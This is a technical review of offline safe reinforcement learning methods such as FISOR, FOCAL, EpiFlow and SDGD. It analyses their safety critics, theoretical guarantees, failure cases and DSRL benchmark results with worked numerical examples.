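### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 establish

Lemma 1 justifies training the critics without the policy. It covers exact critics and makes three statements:

- A policy that chooses the actions with the highest optimal reward advantage maximizes expected reward.
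- A policy that chooses the actions with the lowest optimal safety advantage minimizes the worst violation.
- A policy that takes only actions with Qʰ(s, a) ≤ 0 in feasible states never violates the constraint from those states.

The last statement holds even though Qʰ assumes that the safest possible policy takes over after the first action, while the trained policy goes on to pursue reward. This is because a safe action leads to another feasible state, where the trained policy again has to choose a safe action. The same argument then applies at every step of the path.

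Each link in this chain needs an accurate critic and a policy that obeys the rule exactly. Suppose the next state is feasible but the trained policy picks an unsafe action there 5% of the time. Qʰ does not include this risk, as a critic that evaluated the trained policy would, because the safest policy would never take that action. Zheng and colleagues discuss a related gap in an appendix. Training enforces the rule only in states from the dataset, so the guarantee also requires the data to cover the states that the policy visits. Constraining the trained policy's own safety value instead would bring the coupling back.

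Theorem 1 gives the best policy under an additional cap on its KL divergence from the data. Each action's probability under this policy is its probability in the data times the weight from the table, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the proof, α₁ and α₂ are the reciprocals of the multipliers for this cap. Fixing them in advance leaves no multiplier to adjust during training, but the policy's actual distance from the data then varies between states.

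### A state with safe actions that counts as infeasible

DSRL datasets record costs but not h, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. This scale interacts badly with the expectile. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state have a safety value of −1 and the other half have a value of 25. The reversed 0.9-expectile satisfies

0.1 × (25 − m) = 0.9 × (m + 1),

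so m is 1.6. FISOR labels the state infeasible although half of the recorded actions are safe. To bring the value down to zero, about 74% of them would have to be safe, or τ would have to rise to about 0.96.

The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads from a safe state into this one has a Qʰ of about 1.57, so FISOR classifies it as unsafe too.

A smaller violation value would avoid this error but cause others. The table shows the effects of this choice for τ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, assuming the critics are otherwise exact.

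| Value of h in unsafe states | Share of recorded actions that must be safe | Farthest violation that still makes a path count as unsafe | Highest chance of an immediate violation that still counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 68 steps ahead | about 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 178 steps ahead | about 17% |
| 25 | 74% | 324 steps ahead | about 4% |

The third column reflects discounting, which makes distant violations count for less. The last column reflects the fact that Qʰ averages over chance outcomes. If h were 1 in unsafe states, an action with a 30% chance of an immediate violation would count as safe. Setting h to 25 there therefore protects against two dangerous errors, but it also labels more feasible states as infeasible.

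Zheng and colleagues give a different reason for the choice. They observed that the method worked best when the average predicted safety value was near zero. A designer can monitor this average without running the policy. They kept the setting at 25 in all 26 tasks and used 1 in a separate imitation experiment without reward labels.

A false infeasible label reduces reward but not safety. In the example, the safe actions have a safety advantage of −2.6, which gives them a weight of exp(13), or 150 after FISOR's cap on weights. The unsafe actions have a weight of almost zero. The policy still learns to act safely, but all the safe actions have the same weight, regardless of their reward.

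*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares FISOR's labels with an independent numerical solution for a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. FISOR learned from 200,000 recorded steps, and the comparison covered 60,000 states, half of them from around the obstacle. On average over three seeds, FISOR labelled 5.52% of the safe states infeasible and none of the unsafe states feasible.

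Wang and Zhang point out that a discounted value of zero doesn't mark the exact boundary of the feasible states. But discounting can only lower a safety value, so on its own it would make unsafe states look safe. The expectile is a more likely cause of errors that make safe states look unsafe. In support of this, Zheng and colleagues found that the learned feasible region shrank when they lowered τ in a small navigation task.

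### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, with three seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. The cost limit was 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two groups of tasks. The table shows average normalized reward, followed by average cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all runs | 0.35, 6.05 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
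| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.38, 11.38 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.02, 10.58 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29, 5.94 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |

FISOR was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit in every task. BCQ-Lagrangian earned more reward in all three groups, but its cost was 7 to 11 times the limit. Zheng and colleagues attribute BCQ-Lagrangian's poor results to coupled training.

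### Did removing the coupling make the difference?

Plain imitation trains no critics or multiplier alongside the policy, yet in Bullet Safety Gym its reward and cost are almost identical to those of BCQ-Lagrangian. The simplest explanation for both results is that the data contain a lot of unsafe behaviour and neither method moved far enough away from it. In Safety-Gymnasium, BCQ-Lagrangian had almost twice the cost of imitation, but much of that gap comes from the HalfCheetah task, where BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was 57 times the limit. Without that task, the average costs are 5.7 for BCQ-Lagrangian and 4.6 for imitation. The clearest evidence that BCQ-Lagrangian does worse than imitation comes from the driving tasks, where it had more than twice the cost, although it also earned more reward.

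COptiDICE, whose policy does not affect the rest of training, again had a high average cost, about 6 to 10 times the limit.

The two methods also have different objectives. BCQ-Lagrangian is trained to get as much reward as the cost limit allows, while FISOR is trained to avoid every violation and doesn't use the limit. One would expect FISOR's objective to produce lower cost and lower reward, whether or not the training is coupled.

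Imitating only safe runs with high reward achieves much of the same effect. Wang and Zhang discarded all runs with a cost above 10, kept the 20% of the remaining runs with the highest reward, and trained a simple policy to imitate them. Without any critic, this policy's average cost in the Bullet tasks came close to a limit of 10. Their BCQ-Lagrangian was also much safer in these tasks, with a cost of 1.71 times the limit instead of 10.63 times. Their limit was twice as high, but for an unchanged policy that would only halve the cost relative to the limit.

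Three of FISOR's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, show what its safety depends on. In one, Zheng and colleagues identified feasible states with an ordinary cost critic instead of the safety value function. Average reward in the eight Bullet tasks fell from 0.39 to about −0.03, and average cost rose from 0.10 to about 1.1. The true cost value of a safe state is zero, the lowest possible, so even a small overestimate makes the state look infeasible. The safety value function leaves more room for error because safe states can have values as low as −1.

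The other two ablations used six tasks with a simulated car.

| Version | Average cost as a multiple of the limit | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full FISOR | 0.53 | 0 of 6 |
| No imitation in infeasible states | 4.09 | 5 of 6 |
| Simpler policy instead of a diffusion model | 2.27 | 5 of 6 |

The critics were trained without the policy in all these versions, so decoupled critics are not enough to make a policy safe. No ablation restored the coupling, so it is unknown whether decoupled critics are necessary. A direct test would keep FISOR's safety function, imitation weights and diffusion policy, but compute the critics' targets from the policy's actions.

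Zheng and colleagues' offline adaptation of RCRL is the closest thing to such a test. It learns the same kind of safety value function but trains it jointly with the policy and a multiplier for each state. In CarCircle, its cost was 45 times the limit and its reward was 0.01, so it was not trading safety for reward. But it also replaces the diffusion model with a simpler policy, and that change alone pushed FISOR's cost over the limit in five of six tasks. The failure is consistent with harmful coupling, but the comparison can't separate the effect of coupling from the effects of the other changes.

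Zheng and colleagues also retrained several methods, including FISOR, on a tenth of the data. FISOR still met its safety requirements, while the others failed badly. Zheng and colleagues attribute FISOR's result to decoupling, but the methods differ in the same ways as before, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoupling either.

### FOCAL: following the critic's gradient

Feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning (FOCAL), a November 2026 method by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's critics almost unchanged but trains the policy differently. Weighted imitation can only make recorded actions more or less likely, while FOCAL also moves each action in the direction that the critic predicts will improve it.

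The policy is a variational autoencoder, the type of network that CPQ uses to recognize unfamiliar actions. It reconstructs each recorded action a from its short code as â. For each recorded step, training minimizes one of two losses:

feasible: ‖a − â‖² − λʳ Qʳ(s, â)

infeasible: ‖a − â‖² + λʰ Qʰ(s, â)

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the recorded action. The other term pulls the reconstruction towards higher reward in feasible states and towards lower safety values in infeasible ones. λʳ and λʰ are step sizes that adapt to the scale of the critics, not multipliers that respond to a cost limit. Each recorded step uses at most one critic's gradient, so FOCAL needs no weight to balance reward against safety. It skips steps where the state and the action have different labels.

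For example, suppose the recorded steering action is 0.3, λʳ is 0.05 and the predicted reward rises by 4 per unit of steering. The feasible loss is lowest where â exceeds a by λʳ/2 times this slope, or 0.1, so training pulls the action towards 0.4. If the safety value rises by 20 per unit of steering, the same shift raises it by 2, which is enough to make an action with a safety value of −1 unsafe. Keswani and colleagues prove a general bound on this rise, and the bound grows with the step size and the slopes of both critics. A violation value of 25 next to a safe value of −1 can make the safety critic's slope very steep near the boundary.

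FOCAL therefore loses part of the protection of in-sample learning. Its critics train only on recorded actions, but the policy update uses their estimates for actions that may not be in the data. Errors in those estimates carry over to the policy, but they can't feed back into the critics' targets.

### How critic errors affect the policy update

Keswani and colleagues argue that weighted imitation is more sensitive to critic errors, because an error in the advantage enters an exponential. Their Theorem 1 calculates how much a policy update would vary if one retrained the critic many times with different random seeds. For weighted imitation without a cap, an action with a true advantage of zero, and an unbiased, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the variance is proportional to

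exp( α²σ² ) × ( exp( α²σ² ) − 1 ),

where α is the factor in the exponent, which FISOR sets to 3 for reward. With σ = 1/3, this expression is about 4.7. With σ = 2/3, it is about 2,900, so doubling the error multiplies the variance by more than 600. For FOCAL, the theorem gives an upper bound proportional to σ², which only quadruples.

The theorem doesn't prove that FOCAL varies less in practice, because the bound for FOCAL contains a factor that depends on the policy network, and the theorem doesn't bound all of that factor. Practical versions of weighted imitation also cap the weights. With FISOR's cap of 100 for feasible states, the variance of a weight can't exceed 2,500. But every action with an estimated advantage above about 1.54 then gets the same weight, so the policy can't learn to favor excellent actions over good ones.

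Keswani and colleagues tested the practical version by replacing FOCAL's critic gradients with capped weighted imitation, leaving the critics, the labels and the choice of actions at deployment unchanged. They ran each method three times on AntVelocity and DroneCircle. The cost stayed below the limit with critic gradients, but with weighted imitation it fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit at several points.

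The policy had no influence on the critics in either version, so the fluctuation did not require feedback from the policy. In both versions, the policy still depends on critics that change while it trains, because FOCAL updates both during the 900,000 steps after a 100,000-step warm-up. The experiment shows that training can be unsteady without a feedback loop between the policy and the critics, but with only two tasks, it can't show how common the problem is.

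### FOCAL's scores and the accuracy of its safety critic

Keswani and colleagues also used 26 DSRL tasks, but replaced two of the car tasks with speed-limit tasks for the Hopper and Walker2d robots. LSPC, shown in the table, is an earlier method that also uses an autoencoder, which it trains by weighted imitation.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |
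| LSPC | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL kept their average cost within the limit in every task. FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR in two groups of tasks, but in the driving tasks it had nearly three times the cost for about the same reward. An average within the limit can still include unsafe runs. In CarGoal2, FOCAL's mean cost was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs. FOCAL is also much faster than FISOR because it doesn't remove noise step by step. In the Walker2d task, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps, while FISOR took about 18.

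LSPC exceeded the limit in 11 of the 26 tasks even though it, too, trains the critics separately from the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian, which trains them together, incurred no cost in Walker2d and earned a reward of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for FOCAL. One good task out of 26 doesn't make the method reliable, but coupled training evidently doesn't always fail. BCQ-Lagrangian's scores are identical to those in the FISOR paper for tasks that appear in both papers, so the new table adds no independent evidence about the method on those tasks.

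FOCAL's safety also depends on how it chooses actions at deployment. It generates 16 candidates from random codes, discards those with a positive Qʰ, and executes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it executes the candidate with the lowest Qʰ. The codes vary less in states close to a violation, which keeps the candidates closer to typical behaviour. In CarGoal1, with the same critics, this adjustment gave a cost of 0.80 times the limit, while three fixed amounts of variation gave costs between 1.36 and 1.63 times the limit.

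Those critics make many mistakes. Keswani and colleagues recorded whether Qʰ had labelled each executed action safe and whether a violation followed later in the episode.

| Task | Steps before a violation where the critic labelled the action safe | Steps with no later violation where it labelled the action unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |

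Wang and Zhang tested FISOR on randomly drawn states of the simulated car, a simple system, and it never labelled an unsafe state as feasible. FOCAL picks the most rewarding action that its critic rates as safe, which can favour actions whose danger the critic underestimates. The rates also include cases where the critic's prediction was correct but the policy made a mistake later, because a violation counts against every earlier step in the episode.

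## What is lost when reward values ignore the safety constraint

FISOR and FOCAL both learn reward values that can include reward from unsafe actions, which the finished policy is not allowed to take. These values can steer the policy into a state where it can earn further reward only through unsafe actions.

### A choice between two branches

Suppose an episode lasts two steps and rewards are not discounted. In the first step, action A leads to state X and action B leads to state Y, and neither action earns a reward. In X, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or an unsafe one with a reward of 10. In Y, it can take only a safe action with a reward of 5. Both states are feasible, so A and B both count as safe.

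When reward values are calculated without the safety constraint, X has a value of 10 and Y has a value of 5, so the policy learns to choose A, which leads to X. Once in X, the policy has to take the safe action, which earns 0. The best safe policy chooses B, which leads to Y, and earns 5.

The reward advantage is 0 for A and −5 for B, so FISOR's usual α₁ of 3 gives A an imitation weight of 1 and B a weight of about 0.0000003. More training wouldn't recover the lost reward, because the critics in this example are already exact. The resulting policy is still safe, because FISOR's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the reward values.

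In a navigation task, such reward values are computed as if hazards were open ground. This matters little if the robot can steer around a hazard, and Zheng and colleagues show that FISOR finds direct, safe paths to a goal among hazards. But if the hazard is U-shaped and the goal lies behind it, the robot may drive into the opening and get stuck, because every safe way out first leads away from the goal.

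### The step that fails in Lemma 1

The first statement of Lemma 1 is that a policy maximizes expected reward if it chooses the actions with the highest optimal reward advantage. The proof starts from a standard identity:

Jʳ(π) = J* + E[ A*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(s₁, a₁) + γ²A*(s₂, a₂) + … ]

J* is the return of the best unconstrained policy, A* is the advantage relative to that policy, and the average is over the paths that π takes. The next step in the proof is the claim that maximizing the advantage in every state also maximizes the sum.

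Without a constraint, this is correct. No action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy, and every state has an action with zero advantage. Choosing that action in every state brings the sum to zero, its highest possible value.

A safety constraint can rule that action out. The best remaining advantage is then negative in some states, and the policy may do better by avoiding those states, even if this requires a worse action earlier on. In the example, J* is 10:

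| Path | Advantage at the start | Advantage at the second step | Sum | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, then safe | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| B, then safe | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

A has the higher advantage at the start, but of the two safe paths, the one through B has the higher sum of advantages. Maximizing each advantage separately misses that path because the first choice determines which advantage comes next.

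The lemma's statement about reward holds when there is no constraint, and its statement about safety holds for any reward. FISOR's training objective combines the two, and optimizing it is not guaranteed to produce the best safe policy. The cap on divergence from the data can cause a similar loss, because it can also prevent the policy from always choosing the best action.

### When the loss vanishes

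The loss is zero if every feasible state has a safe action with an advantage of zero, so that some optimal unconstrained policy is already safe when it starts in those states. It is also zero if the constraint lowers the best available advantage by the same amount in every feasible state, because no state is then worth avoiding.

The loss is limited by how much the best safe advantage varies between states. If it is always between −3 and −2, a policy that follows the separate values loses at most 1/(1 − γ) compared with the best safe policy. This bound is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so it is weak for long tasks.

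Whether the policy makes this mistake also depends on the dataset. With τ = 0.9, implicit Q-learning puts the value of X above 5 only if more than 10% of the recorded actions there are unsafe. If the data contain less unsafe behaviour, the policy correctly chooses B. Raising τ to 0.99 approximates the best recorded behaviour more closely, but it also lowers the threshold to 1%, which makes the mistake more likely.

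### Removing unaffordable actions first

The most direct fix is to let the reward critic use the safety critic's output, but not the reverse. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) does this for a limit on cumulative cost. Its method, BCRL, learns the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve after each action. It then removes the actions whose lowest expected cost exceeds the remaining budget and learns reward values from the rest.

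Suppose the unsafe action in X has a cost of 1. With a budget of 0, BCRL removes it, so X is worth 0 and the policy chooses B. With a budget of 1, the action stays, X is worth 10, and A is the right choice. The reward values therefore depend on the remaining budget δ, which BCRL adds to the state. After a step with cost c, the budget becomes

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

With γ = 0.9, a budget of 2 and a cost of 1 leave a budget of (2 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for the next step. Dividing by γ converts the remainder into the next step's units.

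This exact accounting can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 1, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one with an unavoidable cost of 2. The expected cost is 1, so the action is allowed, but if the bad outcome occurs, no action fits the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in stochastic environments.

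The reward critic now depends on the cost critic, so an overestimated cost can wrongly remove a rewarding action. But neither the reward critic nor the policy affects the cost critic, so there is no feedback loop. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL matched or outperformed existing methods on DSRL and on a ship navigation task that uses historical traffic data.

### C2IQL: two critics for one implicit policy

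BCRL's cost critic estimates the lowest achievable cost. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) instead estimates the cost of the behaviour that the reward values describe.

An expectile describes such behaviour without a policy network. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the 0.9-expectile is 9, which is also the average value of a policy that takes the higher-value action 90% of the time. Researchers call this an implicit policy. If the higher-value action has a cost of 1 and the other has none, this policy has an expected cost of 0.9, whereas the lowest achievable cost is 0.

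The basic version of the method, constrained implicit Q-learning (CIQL), extends the reward update to constrained problems and then estimates cost values under the same implicit policy. All updates use only actions from the dataset.

This brings back a dependence between the critics. The cost values depend on the implicit policy, which depends on the reward values. If the constrained reward update uses those cost values, as the design implies, errors in either critic can affect the other. Unlike BCQ-Lagrangian, the loop has no separate policy network that could lead the critics to evaluate unseen actions.

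C2IQL extends CIQL by taking the cost limit as an input, so that one trained model can serve several limits, and by using a cost reconstruction model to convert discounted costs into undiscounted ones. A fixed factor can't do this conversion because the discounted cost depends on when costs occur. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 1 if it occurs immediately but as 0.13 if it occurs 200 steps later, although both use up the same share of an episode's budget. The reconstruction model corrects for this, but it is another learned component whose errors can affect the constraint.

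Liu, Li and Zhang report that C2IQL achieves higher rewards than earlier methods on DSRL while keeping costs within several different limits. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) later reported less favourable results. With a cost limit of 10, C2IQL exceeded the limit in eight of nine boat and Safety Gymnasium tasks, and its cost in Swimmer was 34 times the limit. In eight Bullet tasks, its cost was at most 0.11 times the limit, but this may be partly due to the experimental setup. COptiDICE's cost in those tasks was also at most 0.17 times the limit, whereas earlier experiments put its average there between about 1.5 and 7.6 times the limit.

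### EpiFlow: one value for reward and safety

EpiFlow, which Tayal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, puts reward and safety into a single value function. It asks whether one policy can earn at least a given return z while staying safe throughout. Let the safety margin of a path be the lowest value of −h along it, so that a negative margin means a violation. Without discounting, the merged value is

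V(s, z) = the maximum over all policies of min{ return − z, safety margin }.

If V(s, z) is at least zero, some policy achieves both goals. The best safe return from s is the highest z for which V(s, z) is at least zero. This is the epigraph form of the problem, named after the set of points on or above a function's graph.

In the two-branch example, suppose safe paths have a margin of 1 and the unsafe path has a margin of −1:

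| Required return z | A, then safe | A, then unsafe | B, then safe | V(start, z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The best safe return is 5, and only the path through B achieves it. The unsafe reward of 10 doesn't raise the value of X, because the same policy must both achieve the return and satisfy the safety constraint.

EpiFlow learns this value by bootstrapping. For an environment where each action has one definite outcome, the equation is

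V(s, z) = min{ −h(s), γ max V(s′, z′) }, with z′ = (z − r)/γ,

where the maximum is over actions. The required return falls as rewards arrive, much as BCRL's budget falls as costs arrive.

A function that ignores the threshold z and returns the best achievable safety margin also satisfies this equation, because z appears only in the value of the next state. In the example, that function equals 1 for every z, which would make any return look achievable. Tayal and colleagues observed this failure in their boat task, where the learned values barely changed with z.

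They prevent it by also learning separate reward and safety values, Vʳ(s) and Vˢ(s), and penalizing the merged value whenever it exceeds

min{ Vʳ(s) − z, Vˢ(s) }.

This upper bound brings back the dependence on z, but it has the same flaw as FISOR's reward values. At the start, Vʳ is 10 and Vˢ is 1, so for z = 6 the bound is 1 while the true value is −1. By itself, the bound would allow a safe return of 10. EpiFlow needs both the bound and the bootstrapped equation, because the equation has to bring this return down to 5.

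The merged value depends on the separate reward and safety values, but they don't depend on it. The algorithm trains all three values together, so the bound changes during training, but the policy doesn't influence any of the three.

EpiFlow chooses actions by searching for the highest achievable threshold z and training the policy to maximize the merged value at that threshold. The policy also imitates a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into recorded actions. As in FOCAL, errors in the values of unseen actions can still mislead the policy.

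### Does the merged value earn more reward?

Tayal and colleagues tested this by replacing the merged value with FISOR's safety value while keeping their flow-matching method for the policy. Reward fell in seven of nine tasks and rose in none. The table shows cost as a multiple of the limit, along with reward, for the six tasks that also appear in the FISOR paper.

| Task | EpiFlow | FISOR's safety value, EpiFlow's policy method | FISOR in the same experiments | FISOR in the original paper |
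|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.93, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.00 | 0.77, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.00 |
| Swimmer | −0.04, 0.00 | −0.06, 0.06 | −0.07, 0.10 | −0.04, 0.00 |
| CarButton1 | −0.14, 0.07 | −0.23, 0.33 | −0.27, 0.44 | −0.02, 0.26 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.83 |
| CarPush1 | 0.22, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.28 |

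The replacement experiment supports the merged value, but it doesn't show that two-branch mistakes caused the difference. Cost also rose in seven of the nine tasks, which the two-branch argument doesn't predict. EpiFlow earned more reward than in FISOR's original scores only in HalfCheetah, although its costs were lower in the three car tasks.

The scale of the safety signal could also explain part of the gap. EpiFlow sets the margin to 25 in safe states and −1 in unsafe ones, while FISOR's scale corresponds to margins of 1 and −25. With τ = 0.9 and z low enough not to matter, a state counts as feasible on EpiFlow's scale if at least about 0.4% of its recorded actions are safe, while on FISOR's scale at least about 74% must be safe. If the replacement experiment kept FISOR's scale, some of the lost reward came from feasible states that the critic labelled infeasible.

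In EpiFlow, a violation's value stays negative after discounting, but with γ = 0.99 a violation 300 steps ahead has a value of only about −0.05, so a small estimation error can make the path look safe. The method also assumes deterministic environments. A dataset usually records one outcome per action, so it doesn't show the worst outcome that could occur by chance.

### Treating the cost limit as a condition

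Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid bootstrapped values altogether. Their method, safe decoupled guidance diffusion (SDGD), generates a section of the future path with a diffusion model, executes the first few steps and then plans again. Ideally, the probability of generating a path would be proportional to

its probability in the data × exp( b × return ) if its cost is within the limit, and zero otherwise,

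where b sets the preference for reward. In the two-branch example, a cost limit of 0 excludes the unsafe path. If the other two are equally common in the data and b is 1, the path through B has a probability of about 99%. The choice is correct because the formula scores whole paths, so A gets no credit for a reward that requires an unsafe action.

SDGD approximates this distribution with two kinds of guidance. The diffusion model learns to remove noise both with and without the cost limit as an input. During generation, the planner exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

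(1 + w) × prediction with the limit − w × prediction without it.

A larger w gives the limit more weight. The planner also moves the path toward higher return, as estimated by a separate reward predictor.

If this predictor learns from raw returns, it can pull the path towards unsafe behaviour. In the example, the unsafe path has the highest return, so the reward guidance pushes the planner towards breaking the cost limit. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the return of any recorded section that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the planner would execute before replanning. The penalty is larger than the greatest possible difference in return. If the planner executes both steps before replanning, a penalty of 11 would lower the unsafe path's score from 10 to −1, below both safe paths. If it executes only one, the unsafe path's score stays at 10, and only the cost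 condition counteracts the reward guidance.

The reward predictor now accounts for safety using recorded costs rather than a critic's estimates, so a cost critic's errors can't carry over to it. However, the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the cost limit, so it also discourages early costs that a high limit would allow. A theorem shows that the penalty reduces the extra cost from reward guidance, but the result is approximate and holds only if moving away from early violations also lowers total cost.

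Reward and safety can still conflict while the planner generates a path. In the MetaDrive driving tasks with w = 1, strengthening the reward guidance from 0.01 to 0.08 raised reward from 0.39 to 0.51, but it also raised cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. With w = 8 and the stronger reward guidance, cost was only 0.21 times the limit, but reward fell to 0.31.

With a cost limit of 10, SDGD met the limit in 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks and earned the highest reward of any safe method in 21. It exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.74 in PointCircle1 and 4.56 in DroneCircle, where its reward was also slightly negative. FISOR met the limit in 27 tasks. In the 26 tasks where both methods met it, the average reward was 0.39 for SDGD and 0.32 for FISOR. SDGD should have some advantage, because it can incur costs up to the limit while FISOR tries to avoid every violation.

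Chen and colleagues also report FISOR reward scores close to those in the original FISOR paper on several tasks where EpiFlow reports much lower ones. In CarGoal1, for example, they report 0.47, compared with 0.49 in the original paper and 0.02 in EpiFlow. This makes it more likely that the low scores came from EpiFlow's experimental setup.

Chen and colleagues' results support treating the cost limit as a condition and using reward to steer the path. SDGD, which does this, met the limit in all five tasks they tested. When they swapped the two roles, using predicted cost to steer the path and reward as the condition, cost exceeded the limit in all five. SDGD also adapted without retraining when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. But it makes only about two decisions per second on a professional graphics card, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover almost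 10 metres between decisions.

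## Frozen safety critics, safety filters and separate policies

Designers can also separate training when the agent still acts in the environment. They can train the safety critic beforehand and then freeze it, or leave safety to another module that corrects the policy's actions.

### SQRL: a safety critic trained in advance

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed an early method of this kind, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). Its safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a failure, such as a fall. If I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the critic's target is

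I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ Q(s′, a′).

During pre-training, the robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. The policy and the safety critic learn together, and the critic already restricts which actions the robot may take. During fine-tuning, the policy learns a harder task while the critic stays fixed. The program samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose failure estimate exceeds a threshold ε, and executes one of the rest. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

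Freezing the safety critic stops the policy from affecting it, but the safety critic still influences the policy. The reward critic and the policy also still depend on each other. SQRL also keeps a multiplier that penalizes high failure estimates during fine-tuning, so the policy and the penalty can still oscillate.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted failure probability stays within ε throughout fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action that occurs later, and that every safe state has a safe action available. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With their default settings, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen counts as 0.118 if it is six steps away but only 0.082 if it is seven steps away, so the filter accepts an action that makes failure certain in seven steps.

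In simulation, a four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC, which ignored safety. In a task where a robotic hand rotates a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed the task better. SQRL's learning curves were steadier, while SAC's reward sometimes dropped sharply. SAC had no safety critic, so those drops can't have come from coupling to one. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute them mainly to unsafe exploration, which ended episodes early.

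An experiment in their appendix bears more directly on freezing. They trained the four-legged robot with and without updating the safety critic online, alongside the policy. With the updates, the failure rate was lower and steadier during pre-training, and reward was significantly higher during fine-tuning because the critic was less pessimistic.

### How a frozen critic becomes outdated

A frozen critic's estimates apply to the policy and environment it was trained on. In the earlier braking example, a car moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, can't stop in time if it brakes at half strength. A critic frozen while the policy braked that way would keep rejecting actions that lead to this state, even after the policy had learned to brake at full strength. This error reduces reward but not safety.

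A change in the environment can cause the opposite error. If pre-training takes place on a dry road with full braking and fine-tuning on a wet one, the strongest possible braking might drop from 8 to 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 40 metres to stop, but the frozen critic still rates the state 30 metres from the wall as safe, and further crashes don't correct that rating.

### A separate recovery policy

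The first kind of error disappears if the critic evaluates a fixed policy. Several methods train a task policy to maximize reward and a separate recovery policy to avoid failure. If the safety critic rates the task policy's action as too dangerous, the recovery policy acts instead.

*Recovery RL* (2020) first trains the recovery policy and the safety critic on a dataset, then keeps updating them online with data from the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. The task policy therefore still influences the safety critic and the recovery policy. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains the safety critic until it converges, then the recovery policy, and finally the task policy.

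*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also changes what the critic estimates. Zhang and colleagues point out that the critic in *Recovery RL* evaluates the task policy, which is untrained at first, so too many states look dangerous. In their method, DEA-RRL, the critic estimates the danger if the recovery policy takes over after the current action. A state 30 metres from the wall then counts as safe if the recovery policy can brake hard enough, even if the task policy brakes badly.

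DEA-RRL trains the recovery policy and its critic offline with expectile regression, then freezes both, so changes in the task policy cannot alter them. It also uses no multiplier. The safety components still affect the task policy and its reward critic, because they determine which actions the agent executes.

The table compares three methods on Safety Gym tasks in which any violation ends the episode. Each entry lists the reward, the violation rate in tests, and the number of violations during online training.

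| Task | SAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.6, 75%, 12,375 | 1.2, 8%, 408 | 14.1, 4%, 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7, 73%, 14,850 | 1.8, 4%, 1,006 | 15.4, 9%, 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0, 91%, 31,450 | 7.0, 22%, 546 | 7.0, 5%, 706 |

These counts exclude failures in the pre-training data, which came from an unconstrained SAC run and from random actions. The recovery approach needs many such failures, so the data must come from a simulator or from a robot that can withstand them.

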